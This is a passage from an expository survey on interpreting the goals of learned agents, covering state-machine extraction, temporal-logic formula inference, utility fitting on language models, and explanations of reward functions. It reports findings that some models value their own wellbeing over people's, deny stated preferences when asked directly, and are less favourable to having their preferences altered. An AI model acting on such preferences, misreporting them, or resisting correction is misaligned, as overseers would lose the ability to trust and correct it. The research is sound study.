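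4. Run the combined network. Count each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct feature code as an observation symbol, and record the transitions in a table.
5. Merge states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), which adapts the method, points out that a code with $n$ entries has $3^n$ possible values but a network may reach only some of them. A code with 64 entries has more than 10^30 possible values, and in one experiment a network playing Pong reached 373.

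Koul and colleagues first tried the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct machine. In one task the agent needed only the current observation, in another only a count of steps, and in a third both. The method recovered the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 trials. In the remaining trial the machine was 98% accurate but had 50 states when 10 would have been enough, so a small loss of fidelity can make the description much harder to read.

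They then applied it to six Atari games. These are the results for one of the four code sizes they tried:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before and after merging | Observation symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 → 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 → 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 2,621 → 14 | 119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 415 | 1,888 → 8 | 30 |
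| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,235 | 1,625 → 12 | 29 |

A machine with a single observation symbol treats every image alike. The Freeway agent goes up at every step. The Bowling agent plays a fixed sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which, as Koul and colleagues remark, is not obvious from watching it play. A reward function for Bowling could not have revealed this behavior.

The Breakout machine scores much lower than the network because it fails in a rare situation. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, but the machine never presses it, so the game times out. Koul and colleagues had added random actions to the data used to train the codes, to make the data more varied, but the codes still reproduced this part of the game poorly. Someone who assumed the machine behaved exactly like the network would look for a bug that the network doesn't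 have.

### What merging states can hide

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found the merged machines hard to learn from. Images that look quite different to a person lead to the same state, because the minimisation algorithm preserves only the machine's output, not the meaning of its states.

They call a state a decision point if the next state depends on the observation. One of their Pong machines had 383 states and no decision points before merging. After merging, it had 3 states, all of them decision points. A Boxing machine went from 1,274 states with no decision points to 19 states that were all decision points. This is probably because a recorded game fills in only a small part of the transition table. The algorithm was designed for tables with blanks, and it can merge two states as long as their recorded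 entries don't conflict. The merged machine then contains many responses to images in states where the network never received those images.

This casts doubt on Koul and colleagues' interpretation of their three-state Pong machine as a set of rules from images to actions that needs no memory. Danesh and colleagues, working from the unmerged machine, found that a Pong agent can win without looking at the images. Both descriptions fit the recorded games because this version of Pong is deterministic. If the agent plays the same way, the same image appears at the same step every time, so either the image or the step count is enough to choose the action.

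To find out which decision points mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed their branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and kept each change if the score didn't drop. Their other Pong machine had two decision points. At the one they examined, the machine chose among three loops based on a tiny difference in the ball's position, which depended on whether the round was odd or even. Removing this choice did not lower the score. In all seven Atari games they tested, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, including all 102 in Space Invaders. They compare such a policy to a driver who picks between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

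Because the Pong network was sensitive to the ball's position, it is natural to assume that it was tracking the ball in order to hit it. Pruning is a good test of that assumption, but it produces a different policy from the one the network follows, and it shows only that the choices were unnecessary in a game that never varies. A fixed sequence of actions would probably fail if the ball started in a random position.

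The method gave mixed results on tasks with some randomness. For balancing a pole on a cart, it produced a machine with two decision points. This machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. For landing a spacecraft, 184 of 195 decision points remained after pruning, and Danesh and colleagues could not describe the machine concisely. In randomised versions of the Atari games, different runs mostly passed through different states, so the method did not produce a compact machine.

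Even the readable state machines describe only a procedure, so the reader has to infer the goal. For example, the machine that balances the pole has no state that represents keeping it upright.

### Searching for a formula that matches a policy

A formula comes closer to stating a goal. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) infers descriptions in linear temporal logic (LTL) from an agent's traces, using yes-or-no features of the game as the atomic propositions.

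Too many formulas fit the traces alone, as the parcel robot showed. A researcher with access to the policy can also check what it would do in situations that rarely come up. In *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2024) train a new policy for each candidate formula and compare its action probabilities with those of the policy they want to explain. They search greedily, moving from one formula to a similar one that matches better. They tested the method on a game of capture the flag, a car-parking task and a robot navigation task, and argue that it avoids "catch-all" explanations that fit almost any policy.

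Suppose the trained policy is the wet robot's, and the two candidate formulas are "avoid lava and charge" and the same formula plus the clause about drying. At the start, the wet robot heads for the charger, but a policy trained on the formula with the drying clause heads for the dryer, so that formula matches poorly. The comparison is less clear when a formula allows many ways of behaving. A direct route and a longer one both satisfy "eventually charge", so a mismatch may only mean that the comparison policy happened to learn the longer route. Each candidate also requires training a new policy.

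Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, address a different weakness. On a slippery floor even a good policy sometimes fails, so a formula that every run must satisfy describes it badly. They put a probability on each formula. In their example, a robot should fetch coffee, take it to the office and stay off a decoration:

$$P_{\geq 0.9}[F(coffee \wedge F\,office)]\ \wedge\ P_{\geq 0.9}[G(\neg decoration)]$$

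Their tool, PriTL, starts from a set of desirable policies and a set of undesirable ones, each combined with a model of the environment. It tries LTL formulas in order of size and calculates the exact probability that each policy satisfies them. Suppose the desirable policies satisfy the coffee clause with probabilities 0.95 and 0.92, and the undesirable ones with 0.60 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.9 then separates the two groups. If no single formula separates them, PriTL combines several with "and" and "or". It also limits how deeply temporal operators can be nested, since people find more than three levels hard to interpret.

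Roy, Pote and colleagues report that PriTL found concise formulas both for policies produced by reinforcement learning and for variants of a probabilistic protocol. Each formula is perfectly faithful to the models PriTL receives, because it must hold for every desirable policy and fail for every undesirable one. But it describes only how the two groups differ, not the full goal of either. If all the policies track mud through the office, for example, the shortest formula that separates the groups need not mention it.

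A robot can satisfy the coffee formula even if it both delivers the coffee and avoids the decoration on only 80% of runs, because each clause has its own 90% threshold and the two can fail on different runs. The thresholds can therefore also mislead a reader, who may think the formula guarantees that the robot does everything right 90% of the time.

A policy can also satisfy a clause without having learned anything from it. A robot that never gets wet satisfies G(wet → (¬charge U dry)) vacuously, meaning that the "if" part never comes true. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) treats this as the central problem for agents trained using temporal logic. In its example from FrozenLake, a small grid game, two paths are equally successful, but a clause about resets holds vacuously on only one of them. Success rates cannot distinguish the two, so the paper proposes a separate audit of which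 clauses mattered to the learned policy. Even if a trained robot satisfies the drying clause, a designer still has to test it when it is wet to find out whether it has learned the rule.

### Missing and mislabelled propositions

As Neider and Roy explain, someone chooses the atomic propositions before the search begins. This choice limits what any search can find. Suppose the researcher records only *lava* and *charge*, and two robots each reach the charger after four steps, one wet and one dry. Both runs produce the same trace, with nothing true for four steps and then *charge*. Whether a formula holds depends only on the trace, so every formula, however long, is either true of both runs or false of both, and neither more data nor a better search algorithm can change that.

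A formula can express a concept that has no proposition of its own if other propositions determine it. The robot that learned the rule about drying had no proposition for wetness, but it had propositions for the colours of the water and dryer tiles, and a formula about the order of those colours expressed the rule. The danger is a concept that none of the recorded facts reflect. A researcher who hasn't thought of water is unlikely to have recorded the tile colours that would reveal it.

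Propositions can also be present but mean something other than what the reader assumes. Roy (2024), in *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification*, introduces his subject with a coffee robot in an office where doors 1 and 2 are sometimes locked and doors 3 and 4 are always open. To explain why the robot sometimes fails, he proposes

$$F((\neg d_1 \vee \neg d_2) \rightarrow G\,X\,\neg coffee)$$

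and translates it as saying that if the robot eventually finds door 1 or door 2 closed, it never collects coffee later. If $d_1$ means "door 1 is open", the formula says far less than that. The F requires only one step at which the if-then statement holds, and it holds automatically at any step when both doors are open. It also holds when the robot collects its last coffee, since no coffee follows. A robot that finds door 1 closed, goes round and collects one coffee breaks the English rule and satisfies the formula. Replacing F with G would fix this.

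A second formula is supposed to send the robot the long way round:

$$F((\neg d_1 \vee \neg d_2) \rightarrow F(d_3 \wedge F\,d_4))$$

If $d_3$ means "door 3 is open", this is true of every run, even one in which the robot never moves, because doors 3 and 4 are always open. If it means "the robot is going through door 3", the second half has its intended meaning, but by the same convention $\neg d_1$ is true whenever the robot is somewhere other than door 1, whether or not that door is locked. Neither reading gives both halves their intended meaning. These introductory examples do not affect the thesis's algorithms, but they show how easily an expert can pair a short formula with the wrong English sentence.

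### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Language models don't usually come with a list of states and actions, so researchers have studied their goals by asking them to choose between outcomes. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the letter as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they averaged the results over both orders of the outcomes. They tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

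The answers are not perfectly consistent, so they fit a random-utility model, in which the value of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. To find the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$, first divide the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

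The probability is then $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses $x$ 84% of the time. With variances of 2, it does so 69% of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the procedure tests only some of them, concentrating on outcomes with similar utilities and few comparisons so far.

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence in several ways:

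- **Decisiveness.** Larger models chose the same outcome more consistently, whichever way round the options appeared.
- **Cycles.** A cycle occurs when a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. The largest models had them in fewer than 1%.
- **Prediction.** The fitted utilities predicted comparisons held out from the fit, and did so more accurately for larger models.
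- **Gambles.** If a model's utility for $100 is 2 and for $0 is 0, its utility for an even chance of either should be 1. Larger models came closer to this rule.
- **Free answers.** Asked, for example, which painting in a museum it would save from a fire, a model may name the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Some of these values are alarming. To compare lives in different countries, they fit a curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country, then find the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that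 the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. Larger models were also less favourable to having their preferences reversed in future, though the researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

If these interpretations are right, the method reveals something that inspecting ordinary answers would not, so it is important to know how much the results depend on the form of the questions.

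### Order, wording and exchange rates

The order of the options affects the answers. When they have no clear preference, GPT-4o tends to answer A and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. A model that always answers A chooses $x$ only when $x$ comes first, so its rate of choosing $x$ averages 50% over the two orders. As evidence, they report that the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better when answers are averaged over both orders.

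That evidence supports the averaging more than it supports the explanation. Averaging cancels a preference for a letter whatever its cause, so it would also improve the prediction if the system had a bias toward one letter that overrides weak preferences. Offering "no preference" as a third answer would test the explanation more directly.

To check whether the results depended on the prompt, the researchers repeated the measurements with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and option labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering tasks. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all of these variations, so they are not an accident of one prompt. But the correlation across the whole list can be strong even when some preferences reverse. The outcomes range from an asteroid devastating the Earth to receiving a kayak,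 and agreement about the extremes contributes most of the correlation. For example, if one wording gives six outcomes utilities of −3, −2, 0.1, 0.2, 2 and 3, and another wording swaps the two middle values, the correlation is still above 0.999.

Exchange rates are especially sensitive to such small shifts. If two curves have the same slope $a$ and their intercepts differ by $\Delta b$, the exchange rate is $e^{\Delta b/a}$. With a slope of 1, a gap of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.7 in the gap doubles or halves it. An error of 0.7 is large, since the fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, but with a slope of 0.5 an error of 0.35 would have the same effect. The direction of a preference is therefore better supported than the reported exchange rate, and both are worth checking with direct questions at the supposed rate.

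### Whose utilities they are

Some of the paper's results complicate the claim that a model has one set of values. To place models on a political map, Mazeika and colleagues told a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, that it was a particular politician, and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The fitted utilities therefore depend heavily on the prompt as well as the network, and the answers a model gives without an assigned role may belong to a default character that a different prompt can replace.

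Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more similar utilities, which they attribute mainly to overlapping training text. This result is equally compatible with the models having acquired real values from the text and with their having become better at predicting what a certain kind of writer would answer.

They also tried to change the utilities. They had a language model play panels of six citizens with profiles from US census data, and trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the panels' choices. Its agreement with the panels on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In free answers, it named the option with the highest utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. The training therefore changed the model's stated preferences, including on unseen pairs, but it is much less certain that the training changed the model's behaviour, since most of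 its free answers didn't follow the fitted utilities even before training.

### Formulas and utilities compared

In both methods, researchers supply the vocabulary. Adding an outcome takes one sentence and another round of questions, because the language model interprets the sentence itself, whereas adding a proposition requires a way of detecting it in every state, new labels for all the traces and another search. But a formula at least shows which facts it depends on, while a list of utilities doesn't show what the highly ranked outcomes have in common. Extracted state machines don't need a human vocabulary, because their codes come from the network, but someone then has to work out what observation symbol 7 means, which Koul and colleagues had not attempted for any of the Atari games.

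The methods also differ in how they treat unsampled cases. A formula accepts or rejects every possible trace, including traces unlike any used in the search, but it doesn't show which verdicts are well supported and which are guesses. A fitted utility covers only the listed outcomes, where researchers can test it on held-out pairs. It doesn't predict which steps an agent would take to reach an outcome. Because a formula also covers those steps, a designer who relies on it has more to check.

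Neither kind of fit shows that a system has the goal in question. A program that always chose the option with the longer description would make choices without cycles, and a utility function equal to the number of letters in the description would predict them perfectly, but the program would not represent the outcomes at all. The tests with gambles would expose this program, but not one that accurately predicts how a sensible person would answer. Similarly, the Pong network's behaviour fits "hit the ball past the opponent" in every recorded game, but a fixed sequence of moves does just as well.

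In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, these methods recover behavioural objectives. Evidence about a mesa-objective, a goal that the system uses internally to choose, has to come from inside the system. Mazeika and colleagues provide some by training linear probes, simple formulas that read a value off a network's internal activity, to predict the utilities of outcomes. In larger models, the probes were almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. These models therefore contain the information, but this doesn't establish that they use it to choose, because a network that models human writers would also need to represent which outcomes people like.

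The state machines have an advantage here because Koul and colleagues inserted their codes into the network, so the combined network can act only on what passes through them. If its behaviour stays the same, the codes carry enough information to produce it. The equivalent experiment for utilities would be to alter the internal activity that the probe reads and see whether the model's free choices change to match.

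## Experiments on reading reward functions

A utility function fitted to a language model's answers describes choices the model already makes. Designers train an agent on a learned reward function, so they can keep a fault from reaching the agent if they find it before training. A reward function can be hard to read because it consists of numbers, or because a large neural network computes those numbers. Replacing the numbers with logic would help only with the first problem.

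Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give two reasons for inspecting the reward itself instead of watching an agent trained on it. If the agent behaves badly, an observer can't tell whether the reward is wrong or the training failed. Goals may also be simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. A passenger in a strange city can predict that the driver will end up at the airport without being able to predict each turn. Jenner and Gleave add that designers often want a reward to work in many environments, and can't train and watch an agent in all of them.

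### A reward for not seeing a goal

Michaud and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the known rewards of simple environments, using recordings of an expert agent. The training labels were exact, so this should have been easier than learning a reward from human feedback. In one environment, CoinFlipGoal, the network's input was an 11 × 11 pixel greyscale image with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise.

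To inspect the network, they drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the predicted reward responds to a small change in each pixel. The network received one image from before each step and one from after it. The environment's own code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. The maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image, so it could not be doing the same thing. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it was checking whether a goal was visible anywhere, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They then made images by hand to test the guess:

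| Hand-made situation | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal on the grid | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | well below 0 |

The map narrowed down the possible explanations, but confirming one required the hand-made images. A map shows which pixels matter, but the reader has to work out what the network does with them.

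The fault was harmless in a version of the environment with a goal in each corner. There the network's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Reaching a goal still scored better, and agents trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one. Michaud and colleagues also describe an environment where the fault would be disastrous. If touching some object removed every goal from the grid, an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and get no true reward.

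A formula might not have prevented this. If the designer writes F(atGoal) and a neural network trained on the same images decides when *atGoal* is true, that network could learn the same shortcut. The formula would then accept a run in which the agent destroys the goals, and someone reading F(atGoal) would see nothing wrong. The fault is in the network that interprets the image, whether it outputs a number or a yes-or-no answer.

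### Changes that matter and changes that don't

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the image at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the network was most sensitive to the ball's position, which makes sense because the player scores when the ball hits a block. In Seaquest, it was most sensitive to the score display. Seaquest updates the display on the same step as the reward, so the network could predict the reward just by detecting that some pixels had changed, whereas Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work.

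When they removed the display, the Breakout network's output stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier. This looks like a serious fault in the Seaquest reward. But they also trained agents on both rewards and measured the agents' true returns:

| Game | Score display | Agent trained on the true reward | Agent trained on the learned reward | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
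| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Measured this way, the suspicious Seaquest reward held up better without the display than the sensible-looking Breakout reward. Each figure appears to come from a single trained agent, so chance may explain some of the difference. Even so, the map for Breakout did not indicate that an agent trained on that reward would score so poorly.

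Michaud and colleagues trace the problem to saliency methods treating every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive number has no effect on behaviour, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it completely.

This difficulty does come from numbers, and it affects hand-written rewards too. A tiny increase in the wet robot's penalty changes its behaviour when the penalty is near the threshold for drying off first, but even a tenfold increase has no effect when the penalty is already far above that threshold.

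### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Potential shaping can disguise a simple reward as a confusing one, and Jenner and Gleave try to reverse it before anyone looks at the reward. From all the rewards $\hat r$ that differ from the learned reward $r$ only by shaping, they choose the one with the lowest cost $J$:

$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r\,\sim\, r} J(\hat r)$$

One version of the cost is the average size of the reward, $\mathbb{E}\,|\hat r|$, which favours rewards that are 0 on most steps. Another is the average change from one step to the next, $\mathbb{E}\,|\hat r_t - \hat r_{t+1}|$, which favours smooth rewards. The experiments also tested a logarithmic form of each. Gradient descent adjusts the potential until the cost stops falling. The method needs only the outputs of the original reward, so it works no matter how that reward was written or learned.

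Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on 10 × 10 grids. One reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised both rewards by shaping them with the distance to the goal, with the negative of that distance, and with random numbers. The method recovered something close to the original each time. They judged the results easier to understand by comparing the plots by eye, and did not ask other people to read the rewards or look for faults in them.

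The reward function with the smallest total size isn't always the clearest. In the three-state chain that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, the sizes of the four possible rewards add up to 10. They add up to 50 in the shaped version that seems to punish the correct first step, so the method would rightly reject that one. But they add up to only 1.9 in the version where correct steps get 0 and waiting gets a small penalty, and no other potential gives a lower total. The method would therefore choose this version, which shows the designer a list of mistakes but not what the task is.

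This probably didn't happen in the grids because removing the reward at the goal would have put small rewards on hundreds of other steps. Jenner and Gleave recommend using several cost functions and showing people all the results, which would reduce the risk.

They also applied the method to rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons of runs. On the grids, these rewards remained hard to read. Simplification made the goal square somewhat more visible in the rewards learned from comparisons, but helped less with those learned from demonstrations.

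The results were better for mountain car, a standard test in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during expert runs and found that simplification helped most when the simulated judge had given credit for partial progress. Some noise remained. Because the method had left no such noise when they applied it to shaped versions of the true reward, they conclude that the noise is probably a real error in what the network learned.

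That helps someone debugging a reward, because it separates two sources of confusion. Calculation can remove shaping, which is a by-product of writing goals as numbers, but it can't and shouldn't remove the mistakes of a badly trained network, because the designer is trying to find them.

### Trees and contrasting runs

Another way to make a reward readable is to approximate it with a simpler model. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos (2019) used decision trees, which make predictions through a series of questions about named features. According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos then compared how the features ranked in importance across all states with how they ranked for the reward of a single state. If the two rankings agreed, they regarded the features as a trustworthy explanation.

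Michaud and colleagues object that the approximation may leave out the faults a designer needs to find. In their CoinFlipGoal example, "the agent is on the goal" and "no goal is visible" are true on the same steps, so a tree that has the first as a feature could predict the faulty reward almost perfectly on ordinary data. Someone reading the tree would see the rule the designer intended. Both orderings would also put that feature first, so checking whether they agree wouldn't reveal the fault.

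Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, keep the original reward and explain it with pairs of runs that start in the same state but continue differently. The reader sees the average reward of each run. For example, if a car receives an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the reader may suspect that the reward penalises swerving.

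An algorithm searches for informative pairs of runs using six criteria. For example, it looks for short, similar runs that earn very different rewards. Wehner and colleagues tested it on a reward function learned by inverse reinforcement learning for a grid on which an agent rescues seven people from a burning building.

Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of human readers. It learned from 800 pairs, each described by 46 features they had chosen, and then predicted the rewards of new runs. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. The network learned much more from pairs chosen by the best search algorithm than from random pairs, so the method for choosing examples works. But nobody would study 800 pairs, and people may learn from them quite differently. For example, shortening the runs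 did little for the network, but it may help people because, as the researchers point out, they can compare only a few features at once.

They also describe the learned reward as noisy, often giving different values to situations that look alike. If the reward doesn't follow a simple rule, people can't learn one from examples of it, however the examples are chosen.

### Explanations that a demonstrator can reject

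*Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses explanations to correct a reward as well as to describe it. In its main example, a self-driving car learns from a driver who stops for people walking dogs. The driver would also stop for a dog on its own, but the data contains no such case. The demonstrations therefore fit a reward for stopping for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag.

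The system explains its reward in a chosen state by showing the value and each feature's contribution. A low weight on *dog* reveals the problem even when the state contains both a person and a dog. If the demonstrator rejects the explanation, the system shows explanations from other candidate rewards, asks which is closer to what the demonstrator meant, and learns again.

The mathematics is simplest for a linear reward, which multiplies each feature $\Phi_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

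$$R(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i(s)$$

The gradient of this reward with respect to the features is the list of weights. One exact gradient from the demonstrator would therefore determine the reward, but providing it would amount to writing the reward by hand. It is easier for the demonstrator to choose between two explanations. Mahmud and colleagues show that each choice between randomly generated explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so about seven choices eliminate 99% of them. Saliency maps give less information than gradients because they show only the size of each weight. With four features, up to 16 combinations of signs would produce the same map.

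In one task, lava never appeared in the demonstrations. Saliency maps showed that the reward depended on lava, but without signs they couldn't show whether it encouraged or discouraged touching lava. Explanations that kept the signs gave the most accurate predictions of the demonstrator's preferences in four of the five test environments.

The accuracy of the standard methods stopped improving after 128 demonstrations for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because the additional demonstrations contained no information about the new situations.

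Mahmud and colleagues describe no human participants, so these results assume a demonstrator who reads every explanation correctly. The results also depend on someone having supplied *dog* and *lava* as features. Given those features, a list of weights shows the omission about as clearly as the formula G((human ∧ dog) → stop) would, but neither notation would reveal it if the features were missing.

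### What people understand from a reward

Sanneman and Shah have tested reward explanations on people. Their reason, given in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), is that people who can see what a robot has misunderstood about their goals should be able to teach it more efficiently.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of explanations for linear rewards of varying complexity. When rewards had more features, participants had a higher workload and understood the rewards less well. Showing people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, although showing all or nearly all of it increased their workload. The best alternative was abstraction, which groups related features and also reduced workload when rewards were complex.

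This is important evidence that people can learn a good deal from the numbers in a reward when those numbers are weights on named features. But the study compared rewards only with other explanations of rewards, so it can't show whether a logical formula would have worked better.

In her thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) validated four measures of understanding a reward function in an experiment with people, and found that they reflect two abilities: knowing which features matter and how much, and knowing what behaviour the reward favours. Someone could know all the weights in the wet robot's reward function and still wrongly expect it to dry off first.

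Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) measured both abilities in a later experiment, reported in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They used two 5 × 5 grids in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. On one grid the rewards fell steadily with distance from the best square, and on the other they were random. Participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into between one and eight regions, rather than the exact rewards.

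The researchers measured the complexity of each map in bits. A map with one region has 0 bits, a map with four regions of roughly equal size has about 2, and a map showing all 25 squares separately would have about 4.6. They measured distortion as the average squared error in guessing a square's reward from its region. For example, if a region combines rewards of 1 and 0.5, the best guess is 0.75 and the squared error is 0.0625. Some maps used unhelpful groupings, such as vertical strips, so that complexity and distortion could vary separately.

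Participants ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could find. They also rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The ranking score divides the pairwise orderings that a participant got right by all those that appear in either the participant's ranking or the true one. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, they share two orderings out of four, for a score of 0.5. The path score is

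$$1 - \frac{R(\text{best path}) - R(\text{participant's path})}{R(\text{best path}) - R(\text{worst path})}$$

Fifty-one people completed the grid survey, and the analysis excluded six of them for failed attention checks or incomplete answers. The correlations were:

| Relationship | Random rewards | Rewards that fall with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and path score | −0.68 | −0.63 |
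| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not statistically significant) |

More accurate maps therefore led to better understanding, and more detailed ones generally took more effort. In a second experiment, where rewards depended on colour, distortion still predicted how well people ranked features, but it did not correlate significantly with how well they chose paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the more complicated visual display may explain this. People can apparently learn which features earn more reward without being able to work out what an agent will do.

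The path score is also a lenient measure for debugging. Suppose runs of the wet robot last at most ten steps, so the worst possible return is −10. Someone who wrongly expects the robot to dry off first would draw a path worth 3, while the best path is worth 6. They would score 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81 out of 1, despite missing the only fault.

Other explanations show people the reward an agent expects. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people studied an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars that split the agent's predicted future reward into named parts, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group with no explanation.

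In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot with a misaligned reward names the features it is unsure about, and people respond with demonstrations. Explaining this uncertainty didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Average workload scores were 25.6 with the explanation, 28.3 when people saw the robot's preferred path, and 28.1 with no guidance.

The explanation changed how people taught. Their demonstrations varied more on features the robot hadn't named, probably because they paid less attention to those features. The learning method therefore gives more weight to the named features. But a robot may be confidently wrong about a feature, or have no feature for the problem. The wet robot could hardly ask about water if its reward had no feature for it, and a person concentrating on the robot's questions might be less likely to bring it up.

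### Writing rewards by trial and error

Designers who write a reward function themselves don't have to interpret a neural network, so their mistakes are a good test of whether numeric rewards are hard to work with on their own. *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (Booth, 2024) argues that people, especially experts, must be able to easily specify, inspect, model and revise the behaviour of AI systems, and it begins with how experts write rewards. Booth and colleagues (2023) found that experts who design rewards by trial and error can overfit them to one learning algorithm.

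For example, the wet robot's penalty of 4 works without discounting but not with a discount factor of 0.9. Someone reading the reward can see every number in it, but not which algorithm or discount factor the designer had in mind. A logical formula doesn't depend on these hidden choices until someone converts it into a reward.

Readers can check short rewards with arithmetic. Knox and colleagues reviewed published rewards for self-driving cars. In an invented reward of that type, a car earns 1 for each kilometre and loses 100 for each crash, without discounting. A car that crashes once every 150 kilometres gains a net 50 over that distance, while a parked car earns nothing, so the dangerous car scores higher even though the crash penalty looks severe.

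A reader can find this fault with one subtraction if they think to ask how many kilometres a crash is worth. The formula G ¬crash ("never crash") doesn't trade crashes against distance, but it can't express how much risk is acceptable.

This two-number reward is also much easier to read than the three-part STL rule that Siu and colleagues reproduce. A fair comparison would use descriptions of similar length with equally familiar terms. Much of the apparent advantage of formulas comes from comparing a short formula that uses named propositions with a large neural network that has none.

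### Reward models that score text

Developers often train language models with a learned reward function called a reward model, a second neural network that scores their answers. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes the usual design, a language model with an extra output layer, called a value head, that produces a single number. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person's chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. The training loss is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the person's choice. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is about 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they don't.

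Scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. Since each comparison concerns a single prompt, adding 50 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would fit the training data equally well. Comparing scores for the same prompt solves this problem. The harder problem is that the network's output doesn't include a reason for the score.

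One remedy is to divide the score into named dimensions. Wu cites Fine-Grained RLHF, a method that collects feedback on separate segments of an answer for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Suppose one answer scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on these, and another scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. With equal weights the totals are 1.9 and 1.8, so the less accurate answer ranks higher. A designer can see why from the separate scores, but couldn't from the totals alone. Doubling the weight on accuracy reverses the result. But each score still comes from a neural network, and labeling a score "factual accuracy" doesn't guarantee that the network measures accuracy. It might be responding to a confident tone, much as the Seaquest network responded to the score display.

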